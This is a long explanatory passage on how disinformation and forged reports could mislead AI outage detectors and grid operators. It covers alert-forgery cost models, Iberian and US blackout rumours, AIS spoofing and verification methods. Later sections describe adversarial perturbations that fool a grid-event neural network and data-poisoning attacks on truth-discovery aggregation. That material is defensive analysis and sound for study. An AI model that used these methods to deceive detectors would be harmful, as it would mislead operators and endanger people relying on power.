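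The minister Lord Hendy said in a written answer to Parliament, the Department for Transport's *Railways* (2025), that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report. That was reasonable, because the earthquake was real and many people could have died if a train had crossed a broken bridge. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists the case because AI made the picture. None of these accounts mentions an AI detector that found the picture.

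An energy company that took the same precaution could cut off its own customers. Shutting a pipeline over a false leak report stops deliveries, and inspecting many kilometres of pipe takes longer than inspecting one bridge.

A confirmed energy case would need false public information, an AI detector that raised an alert because of it, and a wrong operational decision based on that alert. Every documented case lacks at least one of these.

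| Case | Role of detection software | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Invented explosion at a Louisiana chemical plant, 2014 | One system collected the posts; whether it sent an alert is unknown | Phoned the company, which denied the report |
| False posts that clients sent to Factal, 2024 | Clients' tools found the posts | Asked journalists to verify them |
| Fake picture of the Lancaster bridge, 2025 | None reported | Stopped trains for about 90 minutes |
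| AI-generated video of a strike on Kharg Island, 2026 | Unknown | No operational response reported |

None of them is a confirmed case in which manipulated public information misled an AI detector and led to a wrong operational decision on an energy system. Such cases may still have happened, since an energy company could make this kind of mistake without anyone outside learning of it.

### How many forged alerts it takes

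When Bauman and colleagues tested the detector at one utility for 93 days, 15 of its 16 alerts matched a real outage, a precision of about 94%. If an adversary had added 16 forged alerts during that period, precision would have fallen to 15/32, or 46.9%, and most alerts would have been false. The utility might still have done best to respond to every alert, because missing an outage can cost far more than a wasted trip.

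Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *c* the loss from a needless response and *m* the loss from missing a real event. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*c* from responding to an alert and *pm* from ignoring it, so responding is better when *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *m*). If the loss from missing an event is ten times the loss from a needless response, this threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

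With *F* forged alerts, precision is 15/(16 + *F*), which falls to 1/11 when *F* is 149. The utility would then make 150 needless responses, including one to the original false alert, and they would cost as much as missing all 15 real events. One more forgery would make it cheaper to ignore the alerts. Until then, the forgeries waste crews' time but give the utility no good reason to abandon the detector.

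The result depends heavily on the assumed costs:

| Cost of missing an event, in needless responses | Precision below which ignoring alerts is cheaper | Forged alerts required |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 30 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 150 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1,500 |

Forging 150 alerts would take at least 450 posts, at three per burst. At the wages the former Internet Research Agency employee described, those posts would cost about $225 to $270. But the utility would probably notice, because alerts would rise from one every six days to almost two a day. Sixteen forgeries would raise the rate only to one every three days, which could also happen in a stormy month.

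The example leaves out timing. Suppose the utility has four crews and each call takes two hours. Sixteen needless calls spread over three months would use 32 crew-hours, which the utility might hardly notice. If all 16 came in one evening, they would occupy every crew for eight hours, and a real outage reported soon after could wait until morning. An adversary who forged the alerts during a storm would do even more harm, because the crews would already have real faults to repair.

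It also leaves out the option of checking an alert before sending anyone. Suppose a phone call costs a tenth as much as a needless response and always gives the right answer. Calling first becomes cheaper once precision drops below 90%, and a single forged alert would be enough, since it lowers precision to 15/17, or 88.2%. Calling would then remain worthwhile until precision fell to 1%, which would take about 1,484 forgeries instead of 150. Real checks take time and are sometimes wrong, so the benefit would be smaller, but even a mediocre check could save many trips.

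A utility that misses an alert may still learn of the outage another way. If customers phone ten minutes later, the utility loses ten minutes, and treating the missed alert as being as bad as ten needless responses far overstates the harm. If the outage has cut off a hospital whose backup generator has failed, the same figure far understates it. The utility also learns which alerts were false only by investigating them, so it can't keep measuring the detector's precision if it stops responding.

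### Trusting the detector too much or too little

People don't usually work out a threshold before they answer an alarm. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. A detector that has been right 15 times out of 16 could encourage this bias, because nearly every phone call to check its alerts would have seemed unnecessary. An adversary who needs only one false alert to succeed would therefore do best against a detector with an excellent record.

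Alert fatigue is the opposite problem. After many false alarms, staff respond more slowly or ignore some alerts. Suppose that after the 16 forgeries, staff respond to only 15 of the 32 alerts and can't tell which are real. On average, they would miss eight of the 15 real outages and make eight needless trips. With the same costs as before, this is equivalent to about 88 needless trips, compared with 17 if they had answered every alert. Fatigue can therefore do serious damage with far fewer than the 150 forgeries that would justify ignoring the detector.

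This calculation assumes a level of fatigue, and real staff might do better or worse. Staff who can see the posts behind an alert might spot some forgeries, and a supervisor might require a response to every report near a hospital. But distrust could outlast the attack, because nobody tells the staff when the forgeries have stopped.

### When no alert arrives

A missing alert delays the response only if no other source reports the event in time. A control room will usually see from its own telemetry that a high-voltage line has failed. Suppressing an alert matters more for a fire outside a facility's fence, or for a local outage among customers who can't get through by phone.

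Staff can make matters worse by assuming that no alert means no outage. Suppose a storm has a 10% chance of causing an outage in a district, and the detector finds 36.5% of outages, as it did in the utility test. If false alerts are very rare, the absence of an alert lowers the chance of an outage only to 6.6%. If an adversary has suppressed every report, the absence of an alert gives no information and the chance is still 10%. An outage desk that cancelled its patrols because there was no alert would be making a mistake even without an adversary.

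If the detector reports a real outage at the wrong location, the crew drives to a place with no fault, and the people affected get no response. The desk may then close the alert as false.

People who call an emergency centre for information can also delay its response by blocking calls from people who need help, as happened in Spain in 2025.

### Calls and rumours in the Iberian blackout

When continental Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, tens of thousands of people called 112, the emergency number. *Thousands Rescued from Lifts Strain Emergency Services in Initial Hours* (Torices, 2025) reports that the calls nearly overwhelmed the service in several provinces and blocked some urgent ones. Andalusia's centre handled about 6,000 calls in a short time, five times its usual number for a working day, and a third of them came in the first half-hour. Madrid's centre handled 1,679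 blackout-related cases between 12:30 and 16:30, including 452 people who needed help with breathing equipment and 287 trapped in lifts.

Most callers wanted to know what was going on. Civil protection agencies used social media and recorded phone messages to ask people to call only in an emergency. Torices does not blame rumours for the calls. Rumours may have prompted some people to phone, but a blackout with no known cause is enough to explain the calls.

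Maldita.es' *Disinformation about the blackout went around the world* traces the earliest rumour it detected to 12:56 Spanish time, 23 minutes after the power failed. It was a fake CNN article in Portuguese, in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, supposedly blamed a Russian cyberattack. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez later asked people to ignore information from doubtful sources and to call 112 only when really necessary, according to the transcript from his office, La Moncloa (2025). He gave strained telecommunications, not rumours, as the reason for limiting calls.

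Another false report claimed that REN, which runs Portugal's transmission grid, had attributed the blackout to a "rare atmospheric phenomenon". The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN published the claim at 16:01, Sky News at 16:03, the BBC at 16:07 and CNN Portugal at 16:08. REN denied having said it. CNN Portugal cited an alert from the news agency Reuters, which later withdrew it. Sky News and the BBC did not make clear whether they had relied on the same alert. The Guardian attributed a similar explanation, "induced atmospheric vibration", to REN and later corrected the attribution.

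A detector would have correctly reported a blackout, but an AI summary written at 16:10 could have cited four broadcasters for the wrong cause, with the grid operator as their apparent source. An emergency centre that repeated the summary would have misinformed the public, and one that believed the cyberattack story might have pulled computer specialists away from other work. There is no evidence that either happened.

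The rumours also gave wrong locations for the blackout. Maldita.es found supposed satellite images that showed France or the Balearic Islands in darkness, and posts that listed Germany, Greece and Belgium among the affected countries. A detector that extracted locations from these posts could have raised alerts for grids that were working normally.

On the night of 29 April, a Russian operation called Matryoshka circulated fake reports in the style of The Independent and France 24. Maldita.es explains that the operation typically asks journalists and fact-checkers to verify its fakes. This takes up their time even if they reject every one, much as forged alerts take up crews' time.

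The volume of false material is harder to measure. Erokhin (2025), in *Analyzing Spanish-Language YouTube Discourse During the 2025 Iberian Peninsula Blackout*, collected 76,398 comments on 360 videos posted on the day of the blackout. The OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini flagged 46.1% of the comments as containing misinformation. Erokhin checked 100 of the flagged comments by hand and found that 86 clearly did. But investigators had not yet established the cause of the blackout, so the model had no settled explanation to check many of the theories against. Erokhin also collected the comments on 16 May, when some were more than two weeks old. The figures describe public discussion and do not show how much work the rumours made for responders.

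### The American blackout scare of November 2026

In November 2026, TikTok videos warned Americans that a 90-day nationwide blackout would begin on the 17th. One showed footage of a news conference, altered so that President Trump seemed to announce the blackout. *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026) reports that the account that shared the footage also urged people to buy cryptocurrency before the supposed emergency.

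The rumour drew on real events. Microsoft's services failed between 12 and 14 November, and on the 13th the Federal Aviation Administration briefly halted flights across the country after a contractor's work on a router went wrong. Several banks had technical trouble on the 16th, and Apple had some on the 17th, the day the government had scheduled a test of its emergency alert system. Officials said that the failures were unrelated and that they had announced the test in September. The figure of 90 days matched a Defense Department plan to help military bases run for that long without the civilian grid.

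The outages, the test and the military plan were all real, and only the connection between them was false. An automated check of each detail would therefore have confirmed most of them, and a language model that scored the rumour's plausibility this way could easily have rated it too high.

The scare took up officials' time. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) posted on Facebook that "there is no secret emergency happening here". PBS News' *Debunking social media posts that claim a 90-day blackout will start* (2026) reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Americans they did not need to stockpile for disruptions to power, water and food. Vice President JD Vance gave similar reassurance. News coverage does not report a surge in calls to 911 or utilities.

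Some emergency management experts told Watford that false alarms can undermine trust in official warnings and complicate the response to a real disaster. That is plausible, but they gave no measurements. Joseph Uscinski, who studies conspiracy theories at the University of Miami, cautioned that a post going viral does not mean that many people believe it, and said most such theories soon fade.

Rumours seem to do more harm after a disaster. Grist's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) reports that they are spreading too fast for emergency managers to keep up and are slowing relief. The 2023 Maui wildfires began when a utility's broken pole threw sparks onto dry vegetation, but people claimed that the government had started them with an energy weapon. Others claimed that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for aid. Someone who believed that might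 have avoided contacting the agency, which would then have received fewer reports of damage.

### False messages that change demand

The best-known study of disinformation against a power grid, *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020), examined whether the fake offer of half-price electricity described earlier could overload a grid by shifting demand to the busiest time of day. It combined a survey, a model of how the message spreads and a simulation of the grid in Greater London, but involved no detector.

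Raman and colleagues used a survey to estimate the rates at which people might act on the message and forward it. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each of them one version of the offer, sent by either a stranger or a friend, with or without a link. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their electricity use and to forward the message.

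People often overstate what they will do, so the researchers converted each rating *x* into a probability in three ways: x/10, (x/10)² and (x/10)³. A rating of 5 became 50%, 25% or 12.5%. These formulas are assumptions and do not come from observed behaviour.

The spreading model used artificial social networks of a million people each. The message initially reached 10%, 20% or 30% of them, and each recipient considered forwarding it to one, two or three friends. In some runs, every message had a separate chance of persuading its recipient, while in others, people acted after hearing from a certain number of friends. Raman and colleagues stopped after one round of forwarding because earlier research on a billion cases of online sharing had found that most spread no further. When the message initially reached 30%, between 9.4% and 26.8% of the population acted on it.

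Raman and colleagues had to build their own model of London's grid because detailed data on the network is not public. They assumed that power lines follow the roads, connected the buildings to nine real high-voltage substations, and counted every building as a household. In the model, a line tripped if the false offer pushed its peak load more than 10% above the normal peak, and every home beyond it then lost power. Each home had only one path to a substation, so power could not be rerouted around a failed line.

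The difference between 9.4% and 26.8% follow-through explains why the blackouts given earlier ranged from 5.6% to 100% of residents. Spare line capacity mattered as much as persuasion. In another scenario, with electric cars in 20% of homes and 17% of people following through, 35.4% of consumers lost power when lines had 10% spare capacity, 5.9% when they had 15%, and 1.4% when they had 20%.

More electric cars made the simulated grid more vulnerable at first, because their owners could shift a lot of demand to the peak. Beyond 20% adoption, more cars made the grid less vulnerable, because the model assumed that the utility would strengthen its lines to serve them. The result therefore depended heavily on when the utility upgraded the grid. If London's grid in 2025 had received no upgrades since 2020, follow-through of only 5% would have blacked out the whole simulated city. If the utility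 had already built enough capacity for 2030, even 100% follow-through would have cut off fewer than 20% of residents.

Raman and colleagues name four limitations. People may not behave as they said in the survey. The simulation leaves out shops, factories and critical buildings, which may have backup power. It assumes that the utility does not respond as demand climbs. The simulation also doesn't apply to homes where software schedules appliances using the utility's own price signals. The study therefore shows that a heavily loaded grid could fail this way, but not how likely London's is to do so.

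Pan, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Threat from being Social*, studied the related problem of which social media users would cause the most damage to the grid if they believed a false message. Their model includes cascading failure, in which power from a failed line shifts to other lines and overloads them. For most of the paper they assume the operator does not intervene, which gives a worst case. They also propose controlled load shedding, in which the operator cuts some demand to keep the rest of the system running. Raman and colleagues doubt that this would protect households, because utilities usually give priority to commercial, industrial and critical customers.

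In both studies the false message deceives consumers, not a detector. To help prevent the blackout, a detector would have to find the false offer in time to warn people. Raman and colleagues suggest notices on local television, but they assume the message goes out only a few hours before peak demand. A detector that looks only for reports of outages would find nothing until the lines had tripped.

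## Checking reports against measurements and signed records

An operator can avoid many wasted trips by checking an alert before acting on it, but the check is useful only if it doesn't rely on the same posts as the alert. Instruments work well for this because they respond to voltage, light or radio echoes, regardless of what people post. Signed records instead show who issued a piece of information and whether anyone has changed it since.

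### What a second source is worth

Suppose the odds that a particular power line has failed are 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. A witness is ten times as likely to report a failure if the line has failed as if it hasn't, so one report raises the odds to 10 to 99, or about 9%. A second, independent report multiplies the odds by 10 again, to 100 to 99, or about 50%. If the second person only copied the first, the copy would have appeared whether or not the line had failed, so the probability stays at about 9%.

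Operators often can't tell whether one account copied another. Suppose an independent witness reports a real failure 50% of the time and a nonexistent one 5% of the time, so that each independent report multiplies the odds of a real failure by the same factor of 10. If there is a 10% chance that the second account just repeats the first, it will also report a failure 55% of the time when the failure is real and 14.5% of the time when it is not. Its report then multiplies the odds by only 3.8, and the probability of a real failure after both reports is 28% instead of 50%. If the chance of copying is 50%, that probability falls to 13%.

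### Four physical checks

| Measurement | What it can confirm | Usual delay | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-meter messages | A home has lost power | About a minute | Homes without meters; lost messages |
| Substation telemetry | A substation or a main line has failed | Seconds | Small faults further along the line |
| Internet connectivity | Many homes in an area have gone offline | Minutes | Cut cables look the same; backup power hides outages |
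| Satellite images of night lights | A neighbourhood or city is dark | Up to a day, longer under cloud | Daytime and short outages |

*Last Gasp Message Outage Notification V3.0* (2010), a design document from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, describes a smart meter that sends a "last gasp" outage message only after the voltage has been zero for more than 45 seconds. The delay prevents a brief flicker from raising an alarm.

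A smart meter sends a "last gasp" message when it loses power, so the absence of a message is evidence that the power is still on. Suppose 90% of these messages reach the utility after a real outage, and 0.5% of meters send one by mistake when the power is on. Receiving a message then multiplies the odds of an outage by 180, which raises the probability from 9% after a single report to about 95%. Receiving no message divides the odds by about 10, which lowers the probability from 9% to about 1%, roughly where it was before the report.

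Twenty silent meters on a street may be little better evidence of an outage than one, because their messages often travel over a shared radio network. If a relay fails, they all stop reporting. To check, the utility can send a meter a request. A reply shows that the meter has power, but no reply could mean either an outage or a communications fault.

Many homes also have no smart meter. *Privacy-Preserving Line Outage Detection in Distribution Grids* (2023) reports US coverage of 75%, or more than 107 million meters. The paper tests a method that detects outages from changes in voltage readings instead of last gasps. When only 75% of the points on a simulated grid supplied readings, the method needed about two extra readings to detect an outage, and its false alarm rate rose by 9.5% to 13.1%, depending on the settings.

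Substation telemetry is faster but covers less of the grid. At most utilities, its communication network ended at the substation, according to Electric Energy Online (2025), a trade publication. Without smart meters, customers' calls may supply up to 90% of the notifications in a large outage. An open circuit breaker at the substation can confirm that a whole feeder has lost power, but a blown fuse on a side street may change the flow at the substation too little for anyone to notice.

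Monitoring services can measure internet connectivity without the utility's cooperation. They send short test messages to many internet addresses and count the replies. When a district loses power, many home routers stop answering within minutes. A cut cable, a fault at the internet provider or a government-ordered internet shutdown can have the same effect, so a drop in replies confirms a loss of internet service but not its cause. Batteries and generators can also keep people online through a real blackout, as they have in Ukraine. The location of an internet address is approximate, so this check is more useful for a town than for a street. It adds little evidence when the sign of an outage is a fall in the number of posts, because people who lose their connection stop posting.

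### Looking for darkness from space

Satellites can help check reports where nobody on the ground will share data. Weather satellites carry an instrument called VIIRS, which records city lights on two passes a night. Researchers typically compare brightness before and after an event. *Multimodal Power Outage Prediction for Rapid Disaster Response and Resource Allocation* (2024) lists several such studies, including some on Hurricanes Sandy and Maria and the 2021 Texas winter storm.

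*Tracking electricity losses and their perceived causes* (Kerber, Duncan and colleagues, 2023) compared the average brightness of Caracas each night with the number of tweets using the hashtag #sinluz ("without light") in March 2019, when Venezuela had a series of large blackouts. Darker nights tended to have more tweets, but the rank correlation was only −0.375 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a p-value of 0.049, barely under the usual limit of 0.05.

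The paper also explains this result in two incompatible ways. According to the text, people would be expected to post after the power came back, but according to a figure caption, tweets were most frequent when the city was darkest. A negative correlation fits the caption. The sample was small (752 tweets from Caracas), and the researchers had to rely on the locations users typed into their profiles. They excluded cloudy parts of each image, so a fully overcast night would have left them nothing to compare.

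The images are much more detailed than the county totals in most American outage data. *GeoOutageKG* (2025) links 300,000 of them to more than 10.6 million outage records, which is valuable for studying past events, but notes that the images are available only once a day. They can't help an operator who needs an answer within ten minutes, and they miss an outage that starts at nine in the morning and ends at four in the afternoon.

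Operators should download satellite images from the agency that produced them. Rumours during the Iberian blackout included fake satellite images of countries in darkness.

### Systems that combine posts and measurements

*Multi-Source Data Fusion Outage Location in Distribution Systems via Probabilistic Graph Models* (Yuan, Dehghanpour and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that combines last gasps, phone calls and social media posts to locate outages. It uses a Bayesian network, a map of probabilities in which each item depends only on its direct causes. The program calculates each line section's chance of failing from the wind speed, nearby trees, and the section's poles and wires. If one section loses power, so does every section beyond it. A home's power depends on its section of line, and a call, post or last gasp depends on whether that home has power.

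The program then infers the fault from the reports. It starts with random guesses about which sections and homes have power, revises each guess in turn using the other guesses and the reports, and repeats this for thousands of rounds. It treats a section as without power if that was the guess in more than half of the rounds.

Yuan and colleagues simulated 1,500 outages at each level of meter coverage on each of three real feeders. They gave the program ten minutes of reports and made some of the evidence wrong: 10% to represent mistaken calls, 15% for errors in interpreting language and 3% for failed meter communications. The ranges below cover the three feeders. Precision and recall here are based on dead sections of line instead of alerts.

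| Homes with smart meters | Precision | Recall | Outages with every section and home right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 83.5–86.5% | 98.9–99.6% | 69.5–69.7% |
| 50% | 91.1–92.8% | 98.9–99.8% | 80.9–86.6% |
| 75% | 92.8–98.4% | 99.9–100% | 88.1–96.3% |

In more than 80% of the cases with an error, the program still found the fault and misjudged only one or two sections. It therefore located the fault in roughly 94% of cases even at 25% coverage, where its results were weakest.

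But every simulation contained a real outage, so the test did not measure how often forged reports would cause the program to detect an outage that had not happened. The wrong evidence was also scattered at random, whereas a forger would concentrate it on one street. Once the program has assumed a state for each home, it treats reports from different homes as independent, so ten posts by one person posing as ten neighbours would count as ten independent reports. Silent meters in those homes would count as evidence against the posts. The program also needs to match each post to a customer, which is difficult because so few posts include coordinates.

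Utilities without smart meters may depend most on social media and have the least data to check it against. T&D World's *Outage Data Is Everywhere* (2019) describes a large New Jersey utility in that position. The utility used AI software to find reports of outages, fires and fallen wires, about 70% of which did not name the utility. The reports often arrived minutes before the utility's own systems raised an alert and confirmed the event. Two employees wrote the article with the vendor's help, and they give no figures for false reports.

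Posts can also improve outage forecasts. Aljurbua, Alshehri and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media Sensors for Weather-Caused Outage Prediction*, added posts to weather, lightning and vegetation data for five western US states and improved the accuracy of three-hour-ahead predictions by 5% to 7%. A post about trees bending in the wind can help predict an outage without confirming that one has begun.

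### Data straight from the utility

Provenance is a verifiable record of who produced a piece of data and whether anyone altered it. The Outage Data Initiative Nationwide (ODIN), which the Department of Energy supports, improves provenance by having utilities send outage figures directly, in a standard format. Oak Ridge National Laboratory started it partly because utilities had no common way to report when they expected to restore power. By February 2026, more than 155 utilities with over 47 million customers had joined (ODIN, 2026), roughly three in ten US electricity customers. EAGLE-I can now take in this data as well as figures from public maps.

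Utilities participate in ODIN voluntarily, and the data comes from each utility's outage management system. Some utilities update the data as soon as that system changes, and others update it every 5 to 15 minutes. ODIN delays the public feed by 15 minutes, but emergency managers can receive a private feed in real time.

ODIN's *Developer Guide* explains how a utility identifies itself. Staff review each new account, which takes one or two business days. The utility's software then exchanges a user name and password for a digital token, which expires after five minutes, and sends the token with its data. This identification is much harder to fake than a social media profile, but the token shows only that the sender had the right password. Each submission replaces everything the utility sent before, so if a software fault sent an empty one, it would clear the utility's outages and look like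 a complete restoration.

A direct feed, like a public outage map, can draw on customers' reports, and ODIN's list of planned uses includes integrating social media for outage reporting. If a utility logged an outage because of a post, the ODIN figure would be based on that post and could not independently confirm it.

### What a digital signature proves

The sample outage records in ODIN's guide carry no digital signature, so someone who receives a copy from a third party cannot check it without going back to ODIN. A signature included with the record would let the recipient check the copy directly. To create a signature, the sender's software calculates a hash of the record and combines it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of the record has changed.

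The Common Alerting Protocol, the international format for public warnings, can carry a digital signature, and the US federal alert system uses digital certificates to identify the authorities that send warnings. For photographs and video, the C2PA standard attaches a signed record that can include the device, the time and any later edits. This record could quickly show that footage presented as a new fire is old. But many platforms remove these records when people upload a file, and most witnesses' pictures never had one, so a missing record is poor evidence that a picture is fake.

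A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this content. It does not prove who used the key or that the content is true. In 2013, hackers controlling the Associated Press's real account falsely reported a bombing at the White House. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the whole state of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction. The warning came from the right authority through the official system, so a check of its origin would have found nothing wrong. A camera can also sign a genuine photograph of a screen that is showing a fake.

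Checking signatures also cannot reveal what the signer left out. A utility could sign an outage list that omits an embarrassing failure, and every entry on the list would pass the check.

### When ships report their own positions

Reports of damage to undersea cables and pipelines are hard to check, because the data used to check a report may be as easy to falsify as the report itself. OSW's *Odporny Bałtyk* (2026), a report from a Warsaw research centre, counts six documented cases of damage to cables and gas pipelines in the Baltic between 2022 and 2025. A cable's operator learns of a break from its own telemetry, but telemetry does not identify the ship involved. To identify the ship, or to get any warning beforehand, authorities rely heavily on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity and position by radio.

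Nordic Warden uses AI to watch these broadcasts. The Joint Expeditionary Force, a group of ten northern European countries led by the UK, first tried it in the summer of 2024. The force's *NORDIC WARDEN enhances protection of critical undersea infrastructure* (2024) describes how members sent ships and aircraft to monitor vessels whose past or present behaviour looked suspicious.

The group activated the system again after Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia, was damaged on Christmas Day 2024. According to the UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system*, the AI combines AIS with other data to calculate the risk from each vessel entering one of 22 areas. Staff had also registered specific ships from Russia's shadow fleet, the tankers it uses to get around sanctions. If the system flags a ship as a risk, it tracks the ship in real time and warns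 member countries and NATO. The group later handed Nordic Warden over to NATO, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Seas and Oceans*. The government's announcement gave no error rates and did not explain how the system handles false positions.

AIS positions can be missing or wrong. A crew can switch off the transmitter, or someone can jam the satellite navigation signal, such as GPS, that the ship normally uses to determine its position. AIS messages also carry no signature, so the recipient can't tell whether the named ship sent them. In June 2021, AIS tracks appeared to show a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while live webcams showed both in port in Odesa.

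Jamming is getting worse in the waters that Nordic Warden was built to monitor. The German Navy sees growing interference with ships' positioning systems, according to dpa-AFX's *Marine* (2026). Walsroder Zeitung's *GPS-Störungen auf der Ostsee nehmen zu* (2026) reports that captains increasingly have to navigate by other means. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) cites an analyst who thinks the jamming over Stockholm came from a ship in the Baltic with its tracker off. A Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia, and both could be right.

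Software that treats a missing position as suspicious would flag many innocent ships during a GPS disruption, and a ship that was deliberately hiding its position might be hard to pick out among them. A second tracking device would not help if it also used GPS.

Radar can check a ship's broadcast position because it detects the ship itself. An echo with no matching broadcast suggests a ship that has stopped broadcasting, and a broadcast with no echo suggests a false position. Coastal radar works continuously but detects little beyond the horizon. Radar satellites can find ships far from land, at night and through cloud, but they pass over only at intervals. At 10 knots, a ship covers about 110 km in six hours, so the next image may show only that it has left. Ordinary satellite photographs need daylight and a clear sky. A radar echo does not give a ship's name, so a patrol may have to go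 and read it.

Even a correct ship position does not show what the crew intended. Two Russian tugs put a Danish municipality on alert by sailing back and forth over subsea cables (Staalesen, 2026, *Russian tugs sail suspiciously over underwater infrastructure*). OSW notes that responsibility for damage is hard to prove outside territorial waters. Proving it is still possible. *Finnish court jails Russian captain over Baltic Sea cable sabotage* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the captain was sentenced to three and a half years in prison and a crew member to two years and ten months.

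### Falsified grid measurements

Telemetry is harder to reach than AIS, but an intruder who reaches it may be able to mislead the AI that interprets it. Niazazari and Livani (2019), in *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis*, tested this on a small simulated transmission grid with sensors at three points. They trained a neural network on voltage recordings to distinguish faults from two routine operations, switching on a line and switching on a capacitor bank. The network identified 99.5% of events correctly.

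The simulated attacker could not see inside this network and trained a substitute on 150 recorded events. The researchers used the substitute to find small changes to the voltages that would cause a wrong diagnosis. With changes of up to 7% of the recordings' full range, the original network misclassified 76% of the altered events. The network could then label a fault as routine switching, and an operator who checked a true public report of the fault against this diagnosis might dismiss the report.

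Retraining on altered examples cut the error rate to about 5%, even with much larger changes. Niazazari and Livani tested the retrained network only against the same kind of attack and left other kinds for future work. They also argue that the small changes could pass the checks grid operators use to reject bad data, but they report no test of this.

Even a small risk of falsification makes a measurement much less convincing. In the earlier example, one report and one last-gasp message gave a probability of about 95%. Suppose that when the report is false, there is a 5% chance that someone has also falsified the meter message. The message would then multiply the odds by about 16 instead of 180, and the probability would fall to 62%. An operator could regain much of the lost confidence by using a third signal that the same intruder could not reach, such as a phone call to someone at the site.

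### Reports that nobody can check

Sometimes no available measurement can confirm or refute a report. For example, a single witness might report a fire beside a remote pipeline. The pressure inside is normal, as it would be if the fire had not yet damaged the pipe. There is no camera, and cloud covers the area. Since none of these instruments could have registered the fire, the lack of confirmation doesn't count against the witness or change the estimated probability of a fire.

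The operator should then record the report as unconfirmed and note which checks were impossible and when the next one might be available. It should not decide whether the report is true based on more posts of unknown origin or a language model's assessment that the story sounds plausible.

An unconfirmed report can still justify a response. With the earlier figures, one report raises the probability of a real event to 9.2%. If missing a real event costs ten times as much as a needless trip, responding has the lower expected cost when that probability is above 9.1%, so the operator should send someone to look.

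## Weighing sources that may be lying together

When no instrument can confirm or refute a report, an operator can still examine its source. Software can score an account's history, compare what different sources claim, and look for signs that one person runs several apparently separate accounts. These checks are quick and inexpensive because they use only posts and public account details, but an adversary can partly control that evidence.

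### Scoring an account's reputation

Khurana and colleagues built their credibility filter for cybersecurity posts on Reddit. They collected 14,500 posts and trained the filter on the 1,206 whose labels they trusted (953 credible and 253 not). One part of the filter compares a post's technical terms with those in the labelled posts. The other uses details such as the post's length, age and votes, and the reputation of any website it links to. It also uses the author's registration date, whether they verified an email address, and their "karma", a score users earn through their links and comments.

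On a balanced set of 506 posts, the filter was right 71.5% of the time. It accepted 69% of the credible posts and 26% of the non-credible ones. In the original mix, where 79% of posts were credible, a filter with those rates would raise the credible share to about 91% but discard nearly a third of the credible posts.

Some of the strongest clues to credibility would also work badly in an emergency. Older posts tended to be more credible, but an outage report is most useful when it is new. Authors with high karma also scored well, but someone who joins a site to report a nearby explosion has no karma yet.

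An adversary can avoid a low score by using an account that already has a good record. They can build that record by behaving honestly for years, as the contributor behind the XZ Utils backdoor did, or steal a trusted account, as the hackers who took over the Associated Press's Twitter account did in 2013. Khurana and colleagues cite that theft as an example of the danger, but their filter would not have offered much protection, because a stolen account keeps its registration date, verified email address and karma.

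A sudden change in an account's behaviour might reveal a new owner. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) finds that ordinary accounts are neither very repetitive nor prone to drastic changes, while accounts in the same campaign tend to change in similar ways. But an ordinary person who has never mentioned electricity may suddenly post about it during a power cut. A hijacked news account that publishes one urgent headline may hardly change its behaviour.

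### Estimating facts and reliability together

Truth discovery algorithms don't need an account's history. They estimate the facts and each source's reliability together, on the assumption that a source is probably reliable if it usually agrees with the others. One widely used algorithm is CRH, short for Conflict Resolution on Heterogeneous Data. It starts by giving every source the same weight and then repeats two steps, which Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) set out in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*:

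1. Estimate each fact as a weighted average of the reports about it, Σwx/Σw, where *x* is a source's report and *w* is its weight.
2. Give each source a new weight, ln(E/e), where *e* is the source's own error and *E* is the total error of all the sources.

A source's error is the sum of the squared differences between its reports and the current estimates. The algorithm stops when the estimates settle.

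Suppose five accounts report how many customers have lost power. Three honest ones say 95, 100 and 105, and two run by the same forger say 500. The first estimate is the ordinary mean, 260. The honest reports are closer to it, so each gets a weight of about 2.0, while each false one gets 1.2, and the next estimate is 214. Further rounds give 172, 147 and 137, and the estimate settles at about 131. By then the honest reports have weights between 5.4 and 6.0, and the false ones have 0.7 each.

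CRH removes most of the error, but the median, or middle report, gives a more accurate 105. The false reports keep some weight in CRH because there are two of them. A single liar would account for almost all the total error, so *E*/*e* would be close to 1 and the liar's weight, ln(*E*/*e*), would be close to zero. Two liars who agree each account for about half the total, so each keeps a weight of about ln 2, or 0.7.

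| False reports of 500, alongside 95, 100 and 105 | Mean | CRH | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | about 100 | 102.5 |
| Two | 260 | about 131 | 105 |
| Four | 329 | about 435 | 500 |

With four false reports, the liars outnumber the honest witnesses and both methods fail. CRH does even worse than the mean because it gives each false report a weight of about 4.4 and each honest one only 1.1 or 1.2. Using those weights for other outages would also discount the honest witnesses' reports there.

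The example covers only one outage, while CRH is meant to compare sources across many facts. A longer record helps identify sources that are often wrong. It also gives an adversary a reason to report accurately on matters it does not care about.

### Attacks designed for truth discovery

Fang and colleagues tested how much damage such an adversary could do to crowdsourcing, in which many workers each supply values for the same items. Their simulated attacker chose some target items and repeatedly adjusted its fake workers' answers to push CRH's estimates as far as possible from their original values. Each fake answer had to stay within the range of the honest ones, which ruled out crude outliers like the 500 in the example.

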